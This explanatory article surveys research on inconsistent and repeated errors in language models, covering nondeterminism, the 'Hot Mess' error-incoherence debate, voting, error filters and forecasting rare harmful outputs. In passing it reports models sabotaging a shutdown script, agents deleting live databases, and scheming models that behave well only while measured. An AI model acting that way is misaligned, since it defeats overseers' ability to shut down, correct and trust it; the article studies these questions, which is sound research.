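The close variants behaved less alike than one might expect. Among the 12 best models, in between 61 and 85 percent of the families with any failure, the model failed on only one prompt and solved the other three in all six runs. A model that lacked the necessary skill would have failed several. Gemini 4 Carbon had an 80.5 percent chance of solving all four prompts every time, compared with 77.4 percent if failures on the prompts had been independent. An evaluator who sees this model fail one prompt therefore learns little about the others.

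In one family of four prompts about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant at least once, with 78 failures in 108 runs. The other three prompts together produced only 11 failures in 324 runs. Something about that variant makes it difficult, although the researchers had checked that it required the same reasoning as the others and had a clear answer. Until somebody works out the cause, failing on that prompt remains an extremely narrow failure mode.

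### Where the errors concentrate

About 73 percent of the wrong answers in the exam came from misreading an image. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31 percent of wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23 percent. Of the 303 combinations of model and prompt that involved a counting error, 173 were off by one or had a single wrong element. Partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, repeatedly caused errors. These figures come from Claude Fable 5.2, which sorted the errors by cause and was itself one of the models tested. A second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, assigned the same cause in 84 percent of cases.

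The smallest models also made mistakes in simple procedures on text, such as reordering letters. In 42 of 132 such cases, the model worked out the right result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

Most models can spend more or less computation on reasoning before they answer. When the researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning from high to low, its family pass^4 fell from 97.5 to 55.1 percent on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 percent on vision tasks. Developers can therefore prevent many procedural slips by letting the model reason for longer, but they can't expect this to prevent visual errors such as miscounting mugs.

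People did best on the vision questions and worst on those involving mathematics, rules, reasoning and language, while the models did best on mathematics and worst on vision. On the final exam, questions that all four people had solved were no easier for the models than questions that one person had missed, so a developer can't find a model's weak spots by judging which questions look difficult.

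None of these scores measures how often models fail easy questions in general, because the exam left out easy questions that every model answered correctly. Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it in four attempts, and they kept a variant only if at least one of seven models had. The filter still let through some prompts that models rarely fail. If five models each fail a prompt in 5 percent of runs, the chance of at least one failure in their 20 attempts is 64 percent. Sixteen of the 18 models in the main results came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts, so the filter did not select for those models' particular errors, though they may share weaknesses with the older models used for filtering.

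After setting aside questions that too many people had missed, Kelly and colleagues had 251 families left. They removed 115 of these because of ambiguous prompts, wrong reference answers, grading problems or variants that had changed the task.

### Why outputs vary even with sampling switched off

Much of the variation between runs comes from the random sampling of tokens. Developers can switch this off by setting the "temperature" to zero, so the software always picks the most probable token. This doesn't necessarily make the answers better. In the leap-year example, the wrong number was the most probable one, so without sampling the chatbot would be wrong every time. The rare kilometre error, however, would disappear.

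In principle, a model with sampling switched off (temperature zero) should give the same output to the same prompt every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test in which a large open Qwen model was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the texts diverged further from there.

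The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps only three significant digits can get two different totals for 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1008 rounds to 1010. A language model performs an enormous number of such additions for every token. The resulting differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model outputs, and every later token depends on it.

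The order varies because servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software divides up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. The size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, so a user's answer can change because someone else has sent a question, even though no information passes between them. A common alternative explanation is that a graphics processor does many calculations in parallel and combines them in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this for the calculations that produce a model's answer, since the same multiplication of large tables of numbers on the same processor gives identical results when repeated a thousand times.

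The researchers rewrote the relevant calculations so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. All 1,000 texts about Feynman then came out identical. The new calculations are slower, and in a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some improvements. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely available program for running language models, adopted the same approach.

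Numerical rounding can change how many questions a model gets right. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that, with sampling switched off, the accuracy of one small reasoning model varied by up to 9 percent when only the number and type of processors and the batch size changed. Reasoning models are especially vulnerable because they write long chains of intermediate steps, so an early difference in one token can lead to a different line of reasoning. Running each question once at temperature zero therefore doesn't remove chance from a test, because the results still depend partly on the hardware.

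### Whether a failure rate holds over time

A failure rate also depends on which questions the evaluator chose. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, asked eight models to read a prompt and list its parts, such as rules and conditions. Each model got the same request two to five times, with caching off. Sarkar measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of parts they shared by the number of distinct parts across both. The average overlap ranged from 0.39 for the least consistent model to 0.96 for the most consistent.

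Sarkar tested whether this ranking depended on the choice of prompts by repeatedly drawing new sets at random from the prompts in the study and ranking the models again. The model in last place stayed there in 99 percent of the draws, but the four in the middle kept their positions in only 27 to 48 percent. A test of this size could therefore identify the worst model but not reliably rank the others. Sarkar also found that the most consistent models weren't necessarily the most accurate, as one would expect if some of them repeated the same mistakes.

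Nobody can now repeat the study exactly, because four of the eight models were no longer available on the service within ten weeks of the measurements. Models that stay available may also give different answers as their developers update them or the web pages they retrieve change.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), staff at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and examined the answers to 22 of the questions in detail. One of their criteria was consistency, meaning that a chatbot gives materially the same answer over time and when the question is worded differently. Many answers were accurate, but the staff found clear failures of consistency in a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

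Some of the other errors in the report followed a pattern that users could watch for. Several chatbots presented rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations, and some presented outdated figures or policies as current. An evaluator can write new questions about rules that differ between England and Scotland and count the failures. An answer that changes from one day to the next is harder to evaluate, because she first has to find out why it changed.

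An earlier Full Fact trial, begun in February 2026, shows one possible reason. Reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models about false claims shortly before publishing articles that debunked them, and again afterwards. They recorded 39 major errors in five months. Three models initially accepted a fake picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair plane but corrected themselves once the article was out. Two Gemini models continued to accept a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission. Grok withdrew an invented remark attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then claimed he wasn't the mayor.

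When a chatbot corrects an error after a fact check is published, the fact check may be the reason, and in several cases the chatbots cited it. But the change could also come from sampling. If a model gives a wrong answer in half of its runs, and someone asks once before publication and once after, there is a 25 percent chance that the answer goes from wrong to right even though the model hasn't changed. To distinguish a lasting correction from chance, an evaluator has to ask several times both before and after publication and compare the error rates.

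Someone checking whether an error recurs has to keep the setup the same. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a connection for software developers instead of the ordinary ChatGPT product, and had given the models links to social media posts instead of the images. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and said that Gemini had consistently debunked the claims when Google retested it on the Gemini website. The recorded answers are still wrong, but people using a different setup may not see the same errors.

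## Systematic errors and scattered errors

Two models can each answer 90 percent of questions correctly but fail in different ways. On a set of 100 questions, Model A always fails the same ten and gets the other ninety right, while Model B has a 10 percent chance of failing any question each time it answers. Pass^k, the rate at which a model answers a question correctly on all k attempts, would distinguish them, but it counts only right and wrong answers. An evaluator who suspects a failure mode also needs to know whether the wrong answers resemble one another.

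The difference matters to a developer who wants to reduce the errors. One common method is majority voting, also called self-consistency, in which the software runs each question several times and keeps the most common answer. With five runs, Model A's error rate stays at 10 percent, because on its ten bad questions all five runs are wrong. If Model B's runs are independent and its wrong runs on a question all give the same answer, the vote fails only when at least three of the five runs do. The chance of that is

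10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856

or about 0.9 percent. If the wrong runs give different answers, the error rate is lower still, since the right answer can then win with only two votes.

### Bias and variance

Statisticians divide error into bias, which remains after averaging, and variance, which comes from scatter around the average. They usually measure both by training a model many times and comparing the results, but the same calculation works for repeated runs of one fixed model.

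The right answer to the leap-year question is 19 days. Suppose four runs give 17, 18, 18 and 19. The squared errors are 4, 1, 1 and 0, which average 1.5. The average answer is 18, one day short, so the squared bias is 1. The runs differ from 18 by 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the variance is 0.5. The squared bias and the variance add up to the average squared error of 1.5.

They always add up. If y is the right answer, f the answer in one run and m the average over all runs, then

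f − y = (f − m) + (m − y)

Squaring the right-hand side gives (f − m)², (m − y)² and a cross term, 2(f − m)(m − y). The cross term averages to zero because the runs above m and the runs below it cancel out. What remains is

average of (f − y)² = (m − y)² + average of (f − m)²

or error = bias² + variance.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) defines "error-incoherence" as the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if all runs give the same wrong answer and 1 if individual runs miss but their average is exactly right. For the four runs above, it is 0.5/1.5, or one third. For a whole test, it is the sum of the variances for all the questions divided by the sum of their total errors.

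Researchers can't average options such as A and C in a multiple-choice test, so they write each answer as a list of numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest. If A is right, the target is (1, 0, 0, 0). They apply the same formula to each position and add the results, which gives the Brier score, a squared error for this kind of answer. A model that always chooses B has an error of 2 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that guesses evenly among the four options has an average answer of (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). Its squared bias is (¾)² + 3 × (¼)², or ¾, and its variance is also ¾, so even pure guessing has an error-incoherence of only 0.5.

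### The Hot Mess study

The study takes its name from a blog post by co-author Sohl-Dickstein (2023). The post challenges a common worry that advanced AI will pursue the wrong goal with perfect consistency, on the grounds that humans are intelligent and still "a hot mess of inconsistent, self-undermining, irrational behavior". Sohl-Dickstein had five people rank 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others rank them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

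Hägele and colleagues used measurements in place of these opinions. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025. The tasks included two multiple-choice tests, GPQA (difficult science) and MMLU (general knowledge), as well as repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. They generally took at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they ran each question three times with each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt, so part of the variance came from changes to the prompt.

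Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning, or with the number of actions it took. Since models reason longer about harder questions, the researchers also compared runs on the same question. The longer half of the runs had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, though the two halves were about equally accurate. Giving the models a larger reasoning budget, however, slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suggest that this may give a model more opportunity to backtrack and correct itself.

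The comparison within questions doesn't rule out every other explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a forum post, points out that a short argument may support only one or two of the options, while a longer one can support more. Answers from longer runs would then scatter because of how the questions are built, whichever model was answering.

Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on all the MMLU questions. Their error-incoherence fell on the easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the researchers call the rise noisy. Gemma 3, another open model family, showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 did not show the rise. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained very small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias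 fell much faster than their variance.

The researchers had o4-mini answer each GPQA question 320 times, giving a probability for every option each time, and averaged the answers in groups of up to 32. As the theory predicts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while the bias stayed the same. The researchers add that an agent acting in the world often can't average over several attempts, because it can't undo an action and try again.

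Hägele and colleagues infer from these results that future AI systems may fail in ways that resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained them for. In a blog post about the study, they imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but "gets distracted reading French poetry", and the plant melts down. A model could still consistently pursue a goal that its developers trained it for but chose badly, they say. They therefore want relatively more research on badly specified goals and on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend.

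### High error-incoherence with identical errors

The inference depends on what a high value means. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability q and otherwise always chooses the same wrong option. Its average answer is (q, 1 − q, 0, 0), so with squared error

error = 2(1 − q)

bias² = 2(1 − q)²

error-incoherence = 1 − bias²/error = q

If a chatbot gets leap-year intervals wrong in 5 percent of runs, always by one day too few, and fails less often on other intervals, its leap-year errors are a failure mode, because an evaluator can say when they occur and what the wrong answer will be. However, its error-incoherence on those questions is 0.95, which classifies the errors as almost pure scatter.

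Making the wrong answers as different as possible hardly changes the result. If no two wrong runs agreed, the error-incoherence would be (1 + q)/2, or 0.975 for the same chatbot. The variance includes the difference between right and wrong runs, and when 95 percent of the runs are right, that difference accounts for nearly all of it. So for a model that is usually right, error-incoherence depends mostly on how often it is right.

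The main measure in the Hot Mess study uses logarithms instead of squares, which makes the effect stronger. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, show that when each run gives a single letter, the error-incoherence of a question is approximately

(1 − share of runs with the most common answer) / (1 − share of runs with the right answer)

If the most common answer is the right one, the two shares are equal and the result is 1, however rarely the model makes a mistake. Graham and colleagues confirmed this by running the study's code on invented votes. Eight right answers and one wrong one gave 1.000, while eight identical wrong answers and one right one gave 0.125. An even three-way split, which most people would call the least coherent, gave 0.940. The formula doesn't apply directly to the study's main results for Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini,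 because those models gave a probability for each option instead of one letter. Hägele and colleagues report the same trends with single letters and with squared error.

A low value doesn't prove that a model has a failure mode either, because the calculation treats each question separately. Model A could fail ten unrelated questions in ten unrelated ways and still have an error-incoherence of 0. Its developer could predict that it would fail those ten questions again, but not whether it would fail an eleventh.

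The result also depends on how the evaluator records the answers. The lawyer who asks for precedents might get five different invented cases in five runs. If the evaluator records the case names and treats the five as equally likely, the error-incoherence is 0.4. If the evaluator records only whether each case is real, all five runs agree and the error-incoherence is 0.

Finally, bias is defined only relative to a target. Suppose a model says in 90 percent of runs that it would accept being shut down and in 10 percent that it would resist. If the desired answer is to accept, its error-incoherence is 0.9. If the evaluator accidentally marks "resist" as correct, the error-incoherence of the same runs is 0.1, because the bias changes while the variance stays the same.

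### Do larger models scatter more?

Error-incoherence can rise with model size even if the answers become more stable. Suppose a small model always gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and gets each of the other 60 right in 80 percent of runs. A larger model always gets only 5 wrong and gets each of the other 95 right in 90 percent of runs. Whenever either model gets a particular question wrong, it gives the same wrong answer. The larger model departs from its usual answer in 9.5 percent of runs, compared with 12 percent for the small model. But its error-incoherence is higher, at 0.59 rather than 0.18, because it has eliminated most of the errors that occurred in every run.

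Graham and colleagues found this pattern in the study's own data. They compared each family's smallest and largest models on the fifth of MMLU questions on which the largest model reasoned longest. The largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models had higher error-incoherence than the smallest. But in all three families, the largest model disagreed with itself less than the smallest, strayed less often from its most common answer, and less often failed a question that it usually got right. Its answers were also less spread out, as measured by entropy. The same was true on GPQA.

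The two sets of results are compatible because consistent errors can make up a shrinking share of all errors while both consistent and scattered errors become rarer. Hägele and colleagues set out to measure that share, so a larger share of variance doesn't mean that larger models behave more erratically.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) classified errors one at a time and found a different trend. Each question that a model got wrong with sampling switched off was asked 15 more times with sampling on, and an error counted as self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, now old, the number of inconsistent errors fell sharply with model size, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. The questions were trivia and school-level science, so this agrees with what Hägele and colleagues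 found on easy questions. Self-consistent errors are also harder to detect. One common detector flags an answer when repeated runs disagree in meaning. On science questions, it scored 0.88 at separating one Llama model's inconsistent errors from right answers, but only 0.46 for self-consistent errors, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### The dispute over future accidents

In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the forum user RobertM argued that the study gives "incoherence" a technical meaning, then draws conclusions that hold only for the ordinary meaning. A broken program that always prints the same answer has an error-incoherence of 0, though nobody would call it a coherent agent. RobertM also thought the study emphasized its results on model size too much given how mixed they were, since Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of MMLU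 questions.

In the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one co-author agreed that the paper's terminology had caused confusion and said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. Another apologised for parts of the blog post, which the team revised, but defended the paper. He argued that trends measured in small models have often continued in much larger ones, which makes them a better guide to future systems than thought experiments. If a powerful model's failures came mostly from variance, any unwanted goal it pursued would at least differ from one run to the next.

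High error-incoherence alone doesn't show that a system's errors are scattered. Suppose an agent handles 99% of tasks correctly and, in the other 1%, always sends customer records to the same outside address. Its error-incoherence is 0.99, but a company that runs it a million times should expect about 10,000 identical leaks.

RobertM had also objected that the paper nearly rules out schemers, models that hide their aims. The author replied that a schemer would show up as bias, because it consistently brings about an outcome that its developers don't want. RobertM told another commenter that schemers would look friendly while anyone was measuring them. Scheming does count as bias, but evaluators can calculate bias only from the answers they collect. A model that gives the desired answers throughout the test and misbehaves afterwards adds no bias to the result.

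A commenter offered a better argument for the inference. A capable system with a wrong goal would usually have no reason to act at random, so its failures should be consistent in a way that ordinary mistakes need not be, and scattered failures would count somewhat against a hidden goal. Another commenter replied that randomising is often the best strategy. A skilled poker player bluffs unpredictably, so this measure would make her seem incoherent however well she played. Even the commenter who made the argument thought the study should be presented as "extremely weak evidence" that highly capable systems will fail through incoherence more often than through hidden plans. That seems about right, because the study shows that these models' errors vary more from run to run on long tasks, but not that the wrong runs lack a common pattern.

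### Contradictions in newer models

Runs can also differ for reasons other than confusion. Graham and colleagues cite an experiment in which models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish a series of problems. When other researchers stated clearly in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, most of the resistance disappeared. The original instructions had been ambiguous, and models had interpreted them differently from run to run. A model may also have no preference between two options and pick one more or less at random.

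To rule out both explanations, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions with either high stakes or a clearly desirable answer. In one, the user has had four beers and asks whether it's fine to drive home. They asked each model every question 20 times, and Claude Opus 4.8 grouped the answers so that no one could sincerely hold answers from two different groups. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. Each model took a single position on between 71 and 94 percent of the questions.

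Models that researchers had trained on narrow, harmful material did much worse. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4 positions and, when asked who it was, gave five incompatible identities in 20 runs. Safety researchers often use such models to represent misaligned AI, usually assuming that the models have stable goals or a stable persona, but measuring how often they give harmful answers can't test that assumption.

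The results for newer models are reassuring only about contradictions on short, clear questions. Graham and colleagues switched reasoning off for most of the models that offer it and included no long tasks, so the experiment doesn't test the finding that errors scatter more as reasoning gets longer.

### How often wrong answers coincide

To find out whether wrong answers have the same form, an evaluator can set the right ones aside and compare the rest. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, uses the probability that two wrong answers to the same question, drawn at random, are identical. If n runs are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, this "collision index" is

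C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

where the sum covers all the different wrong answers. Suppose eight runs of the leap-year question include three right answers, four answers of 18 and one of 17. Then C is (4 × 3 + 1 × 0)/(5 × 4), or 0.6. If all five wrong runs had said 18, it would be 1.

Althoubi ran two Qwen3 models on five tests, eight times per question, with their reasoning mode on and off and nothing else about the models changed. With reasoning on, wrong answers coincided more often in all ten comparisons. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the smaller model's index was 0.51 with reasoning and 0.38 without. On a ten-option test of general knowledge, it was 0.75 with reasoning and 0.60 without. Models that reason make fewer errors, so the remaining ones might come from questions with an especially tempting wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions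 that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode. Nine of the ten comparisons had enough such questions, and the difference remained in all nine.

This is compatible with the finding that longer reasoning goes with more error-incoherence. Althoubi switched reasoning on and off, while Hägele and colleagues compared longer with shorter reasoning. The two studies also measured different things. If reasoning turns a question that a model always fails into one it fails three times in eight, error-incoherence rises because of the right answers, even if the three wrong answers are identical.

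When several runs of a model agree on a wrong answer, it is often because the model tends to give that answer to that particular question. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined batches of runs in which the most common answer was wrong. The researchers simulated new batches by drawing each answer independently, using the model's accuracy and its distribution of wrong answers on that question, both estimated from other batches. For GPT-4.1, the simulation reproduced 81 to 93 percent of the agreement on GPQA and 59 to 78 percent on a mathematics competition with open answers. For five open models, it reproduced practically all of the agreement. The researchers had collected the open models' answers by a different procedure, so they can't say whether the models themselves account for the difference.

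Voting can't remove this kind of error and may make it more frequent. On the leap-year question, the chatbot answers 18 in 65 percent of runs and 19, the correct answer, in 30 percent, so a vote over a hundred runs would almost always return 18. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) calls this effect "backfire" and measures it in two small models. According to Althoubi's summary, voting lowered the expected accuracy on 57 percent of the GPQA questions for one model and 66 percent for the other.

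Errors that are only partly shared still reduce the value of extra runs. *Model Capability Dominates*, a report on a mathematics contest, estimates the number of independent votes that N runs are worth as

N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two runs. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the example of eight runs with a correlation of 0.3, which are worth about 2.6 independent votes. Telling each run to use a different strategy seemed an obvious way to lower the correlation, but it didn't solve the problem.

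In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), researchers asked a Gemini model questions about film clips and took a majority vote over three runs. The vote scored 77.4, below both an ordinary single call (78.5) and the best of the three runs (80.2). When Gemini got a question wrong, at least two runs often shared the same misreading, such as counting one person twice because she appeared in two shots.

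## Predictability in form

When a model's wrong answers tend to be alike, an evaluator can try to predict which inputs a failure will occur on, how often it will occur, what the wrong output will look like, and how long her description of it will stay true. For the leap-year error, she can predict the first three, but not whether the description will still hold after the developer's next update.

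People can often make one of these predictions without being able to make the others. A company may know that coding agents sometimes delete live databases without knowing how often, and a lawyer may know that a chatbot is likely to invent a court case without knowing which one. Masnick reported on the website Techdirt in June 2026 that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US campaign group, had cited fake cases in court and then filed a corrected brief with more fake cases. A list of the fake cases in the first brief would not have helped anyone find the new ones.

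Even the content of an invented citation is partly predictable. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimates that 146,932 references from 2025 alone were invented. These disproportionately credited men and already prominent scholars, so a famous name is a poor reason to trust a reference.

### Filters that recognise a model's errors

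Some wrong outputs have a form simple enough for a few lines of code to recognise. In *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni (2026) built PALLA, a program that writes such code in the form of "prefix filters". These are short functions that check the text a model has written so far and signal if it has already gone wrong or probably will.

The researchers tested five small open models, all now old, on four tasks: writing functions in MLIR (a language used inside compilers), writing drug-like molecules in a text notation, solving programming problems in TypeScript, and summarising workplace dialogues without revealing private data. For each task, existing software could decide whether an output was acceptable. For example, a compiler checked the programs.

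PALLA first collects between 50 and 500 outputs from a model, separates the good from the bad, and sorts the bad ones by type of error. A larger model, GPT-5.4-mini, then gets examples of good and bad outputs and proposes filters. PALLA keeps a filter only if it catches bad outputs and rarely rejects good ones. If a filter fails this check, GPT-5.4-mini gets the reason and tries again, up to a set limit. The procedure runs three times, because blocking the most common errors can expose others.

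A filter can usefully reject a pattern that the programming language allows if the model rarely produces that pattern in correct answers. One filter for the smallest Qwen model rejects any TypeScript answer that starts with blank space. Blank space is harmless in TypeScript, but when this model starts with it, the rest of the answer is almost always empty. The same filter would be useless for Gemma, which often puts a new line before a valid program.

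The table gives the percentage of each model's bad outputs that its filters caught in total, followed by the percentage that the three most active ones caught.

| Task | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLIR | 74.7 / 33.5 | 74.2 / 51.7 | 84.8 / 40.0 | 49.2 / 22.0 | 64.2 / 27.3 |
| Molecules | 44.9 / 16.8 | 58.1 / 35.5 | 46.5 / 38.4 | 59.6 / 48.2 | 74.3 / 62.4 |
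| Summaries | 95.3 / 75.5 | 92.7 / 48.8 | 82.7 / 42.3 | 90.8 / 32.3 | 55.6 / 33.3 |
| TypeScript | 99.3 / 75.2 | 71.3 / 16.5 | 74.4 / 35.9 | 94.1 / 57.5 | 4.0 / 0.0 |

PALLA found 20 filters for Qwen 7B on MLIR. One of them, which only looks for three operations that don't exist in the language, caught 35 percent of the errors by itself. But high totals can require many more filters, such as the 132 needed to reach 99.3 percent for the smallest Qwen model on TypeScript.

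The filters missed about half of Llama's errors on MLIR and nearly all of Gemma's on TypeScript. Gemma's programs compiled 95 percent of the time, leaving only 25 failures to learn from. The better a model is, the more outputs a developer has to collect before the remaining errors show a pattern. Some errors can't be recognised from the start of a text. If "list.print" is invalid but "list.printAll" is valid, a filter that stops the model at "list.print" blocks both. Because only programs that fail to compile count as errors, a program that compiles but gives the wrong result passes.

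The filters depend only on predicting the form of an error, not the input that causes it. The software can discard the text and start again as soon as Qwen uses a non-existent operation, whichever programming problem led to it. On TypeScript problems that PALLA had not learned from, this raised the share of programs that compiled from 16 to 70 percent for one model. The filters also changed which errors remained. After the first round, the smallest Qwen model's most common syntax error fell from 260 in 500 outputs to 7, but another type rose from 23 to 51. A developer who acts on a description of a model's errors may therefore need a new description afterwards.

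How well the filters work for other models depends on the task. On MLIR, a model's own filters caught 69.4 percent of its errors on average, but filters from other models caught only 24.4 percent. On molecules, the figures were 56.7 and 13.9 percent. Filters for the summaries transferred much better (83.4 and 68.1 percent), because all the models leaked names in similar phrases, such as "approved by John". Filters seemed to transfer almost perfectly on TypeScript, but false alarms like the one about Gemma's new lines inflated that result.

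### Forecasting how often a rare failure will occur

A developer can know what a failure looks like without knowing how often it will happen once millions of people use the system. If 1,000 test runs produce no failure, the 3/n rule puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 0.3 percent, which still allows about 3,000 failures in a million requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a small test to forecast failures too rare to appear in it, by measuring how close each request came to causing one.

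The elicitation probability is the chance that a given request produces an unwanted behaviour in a single run. A request that produces it once in 10,000 runs will almost certainly look safe in a test. But a language model computes a probability for every token, so researchers can calculate how likely the model was to produce a particular harmful sentence even if it never did.

Most of the risk usually comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and a larger set of requests will tend to contain worse ones. Let p(n) be the probability that only one request in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n,

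−ln p(n) = c · n^(−k)

where c and k are constants. They estimate both from the ten highest probabilities in the test. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of only three patterns, whatever the rest of the sample looks like, and the formula corresponds to one of the three, the Gumbel distribution.

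Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the worst request in 100 fails with a probability p of about 0.00005 and the worst in 1,000 with a probability of about 0.007. The values of −ln p are about 10 and 5, so making the set of requests ten times larger halves −ln p. If this pattern continues, −ln p will be 2.5 for 10,000 requests and 1.25 for 100,000, which correspond to failure probabilities of about 8 and 29 percent. The developer should then expect the worst of 100,000 requests to fail more than a quarter of the time, even though every request in the test had a failure probability below 1 percent.

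To test the method, the researchers had a model write large numbers of requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used up to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst one among as many as 90,000, for two Claude models from 2024 and the versions of them from before their second stage of training. The forecasts missed by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale), although 72 percent were within a factor of ten, so a few must have missed by far more than the average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the requests instead of only the worst ten, missed by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the new method. An underestimate could persuade a developer to release an unsafe model.

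The difference was larger when the researchers forecast what fraction of requests would exceed a given probability, such as 50 percent. Their method was off by a factor of six or seven on average, and the bell curve by a factor of several thousand. In a smaller and more realistic test, they ran each request at least 100 times and counted any answer with a telltale keyword as harmful. In 75 percent of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst request would produce a harmful answer in more than half of its runs.

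A low rate of harmful answers can add up over many requests, even if no single request is especially dangerous. If each of 100,000 requests has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is about 63 percent.

Jones and colleagues drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source. Real attackers change their requests once they see what works, and customers find new uses for a model, so the rate could rise for reasons the test can't reveal. The researchers also checked the forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, while popular chatbots handle billions of requests. Each forecast relies on only ten points, so one unusual request in the test can shift it considerably. The researchers also had to define the behaviour before they could forecast its rate, so the method can't be used to forecast a failure nobody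 has thought of.

### Whether people can use a description

A description that works for a program may not work for a person, who has to remember it and recognise the questions it applies to. In 2023 Mozannar and colleagues used software to group GPT-3.5-turbo's errors on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and describe each group in words, then taught people the descriptions. The lesson didn't help people answer MMLU questions more accurately with the model's assistance, though a similar lesson about an image-recognition model had worked. Stringham and colleagues investigated why the lesson failed and ruled out a lack of patterns, because several MMLU subjects covered enough questions and had a high enough error ratio to be worth teaching.

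The software might have described the patterns badly. To check, Stringham and colleagues used known patterns, such as MMLU subjects and types of school mathematics problems on which a model got at least a third of the questions wrong. They removed the labels and tested whether four methods could recover the patterns. A language model, o3-mini, graded the best match for each pattern from 1 to 5, and its grades were very close to a human judge's. The researchers considered descriptions that scored 4 detailed enough for teaching, but those that scored 3 often left out something important.

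The simplest method, which shows GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asks what they have in common, received average grades between 2.9 and 4.5, depending on the model and the questions. Mozannar and colleagues' method never scored above 3.25. Also showing the software the model's reasoning gave mixed results and sometimes led to vague descriptions of how complex a problem was or how many steps it took. These grades measure only how well a method recovers known patterns, so a method lost nothing by also listing patterns that didn't exist.

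Poor descriptions can't be the whole explanation, because Stringham and colleagues then taught people the same descriptions and found a benefit using a different measure. Mozannar and colleagues had counted how many questions a person and the model got right together, but someone who knows that the model is bad at statistics may be no better at it herself and accept its answer anyway. Stringham and colleagues instead asked people whether they would use the model for each question, and compared their responses with the questions it got wrong.

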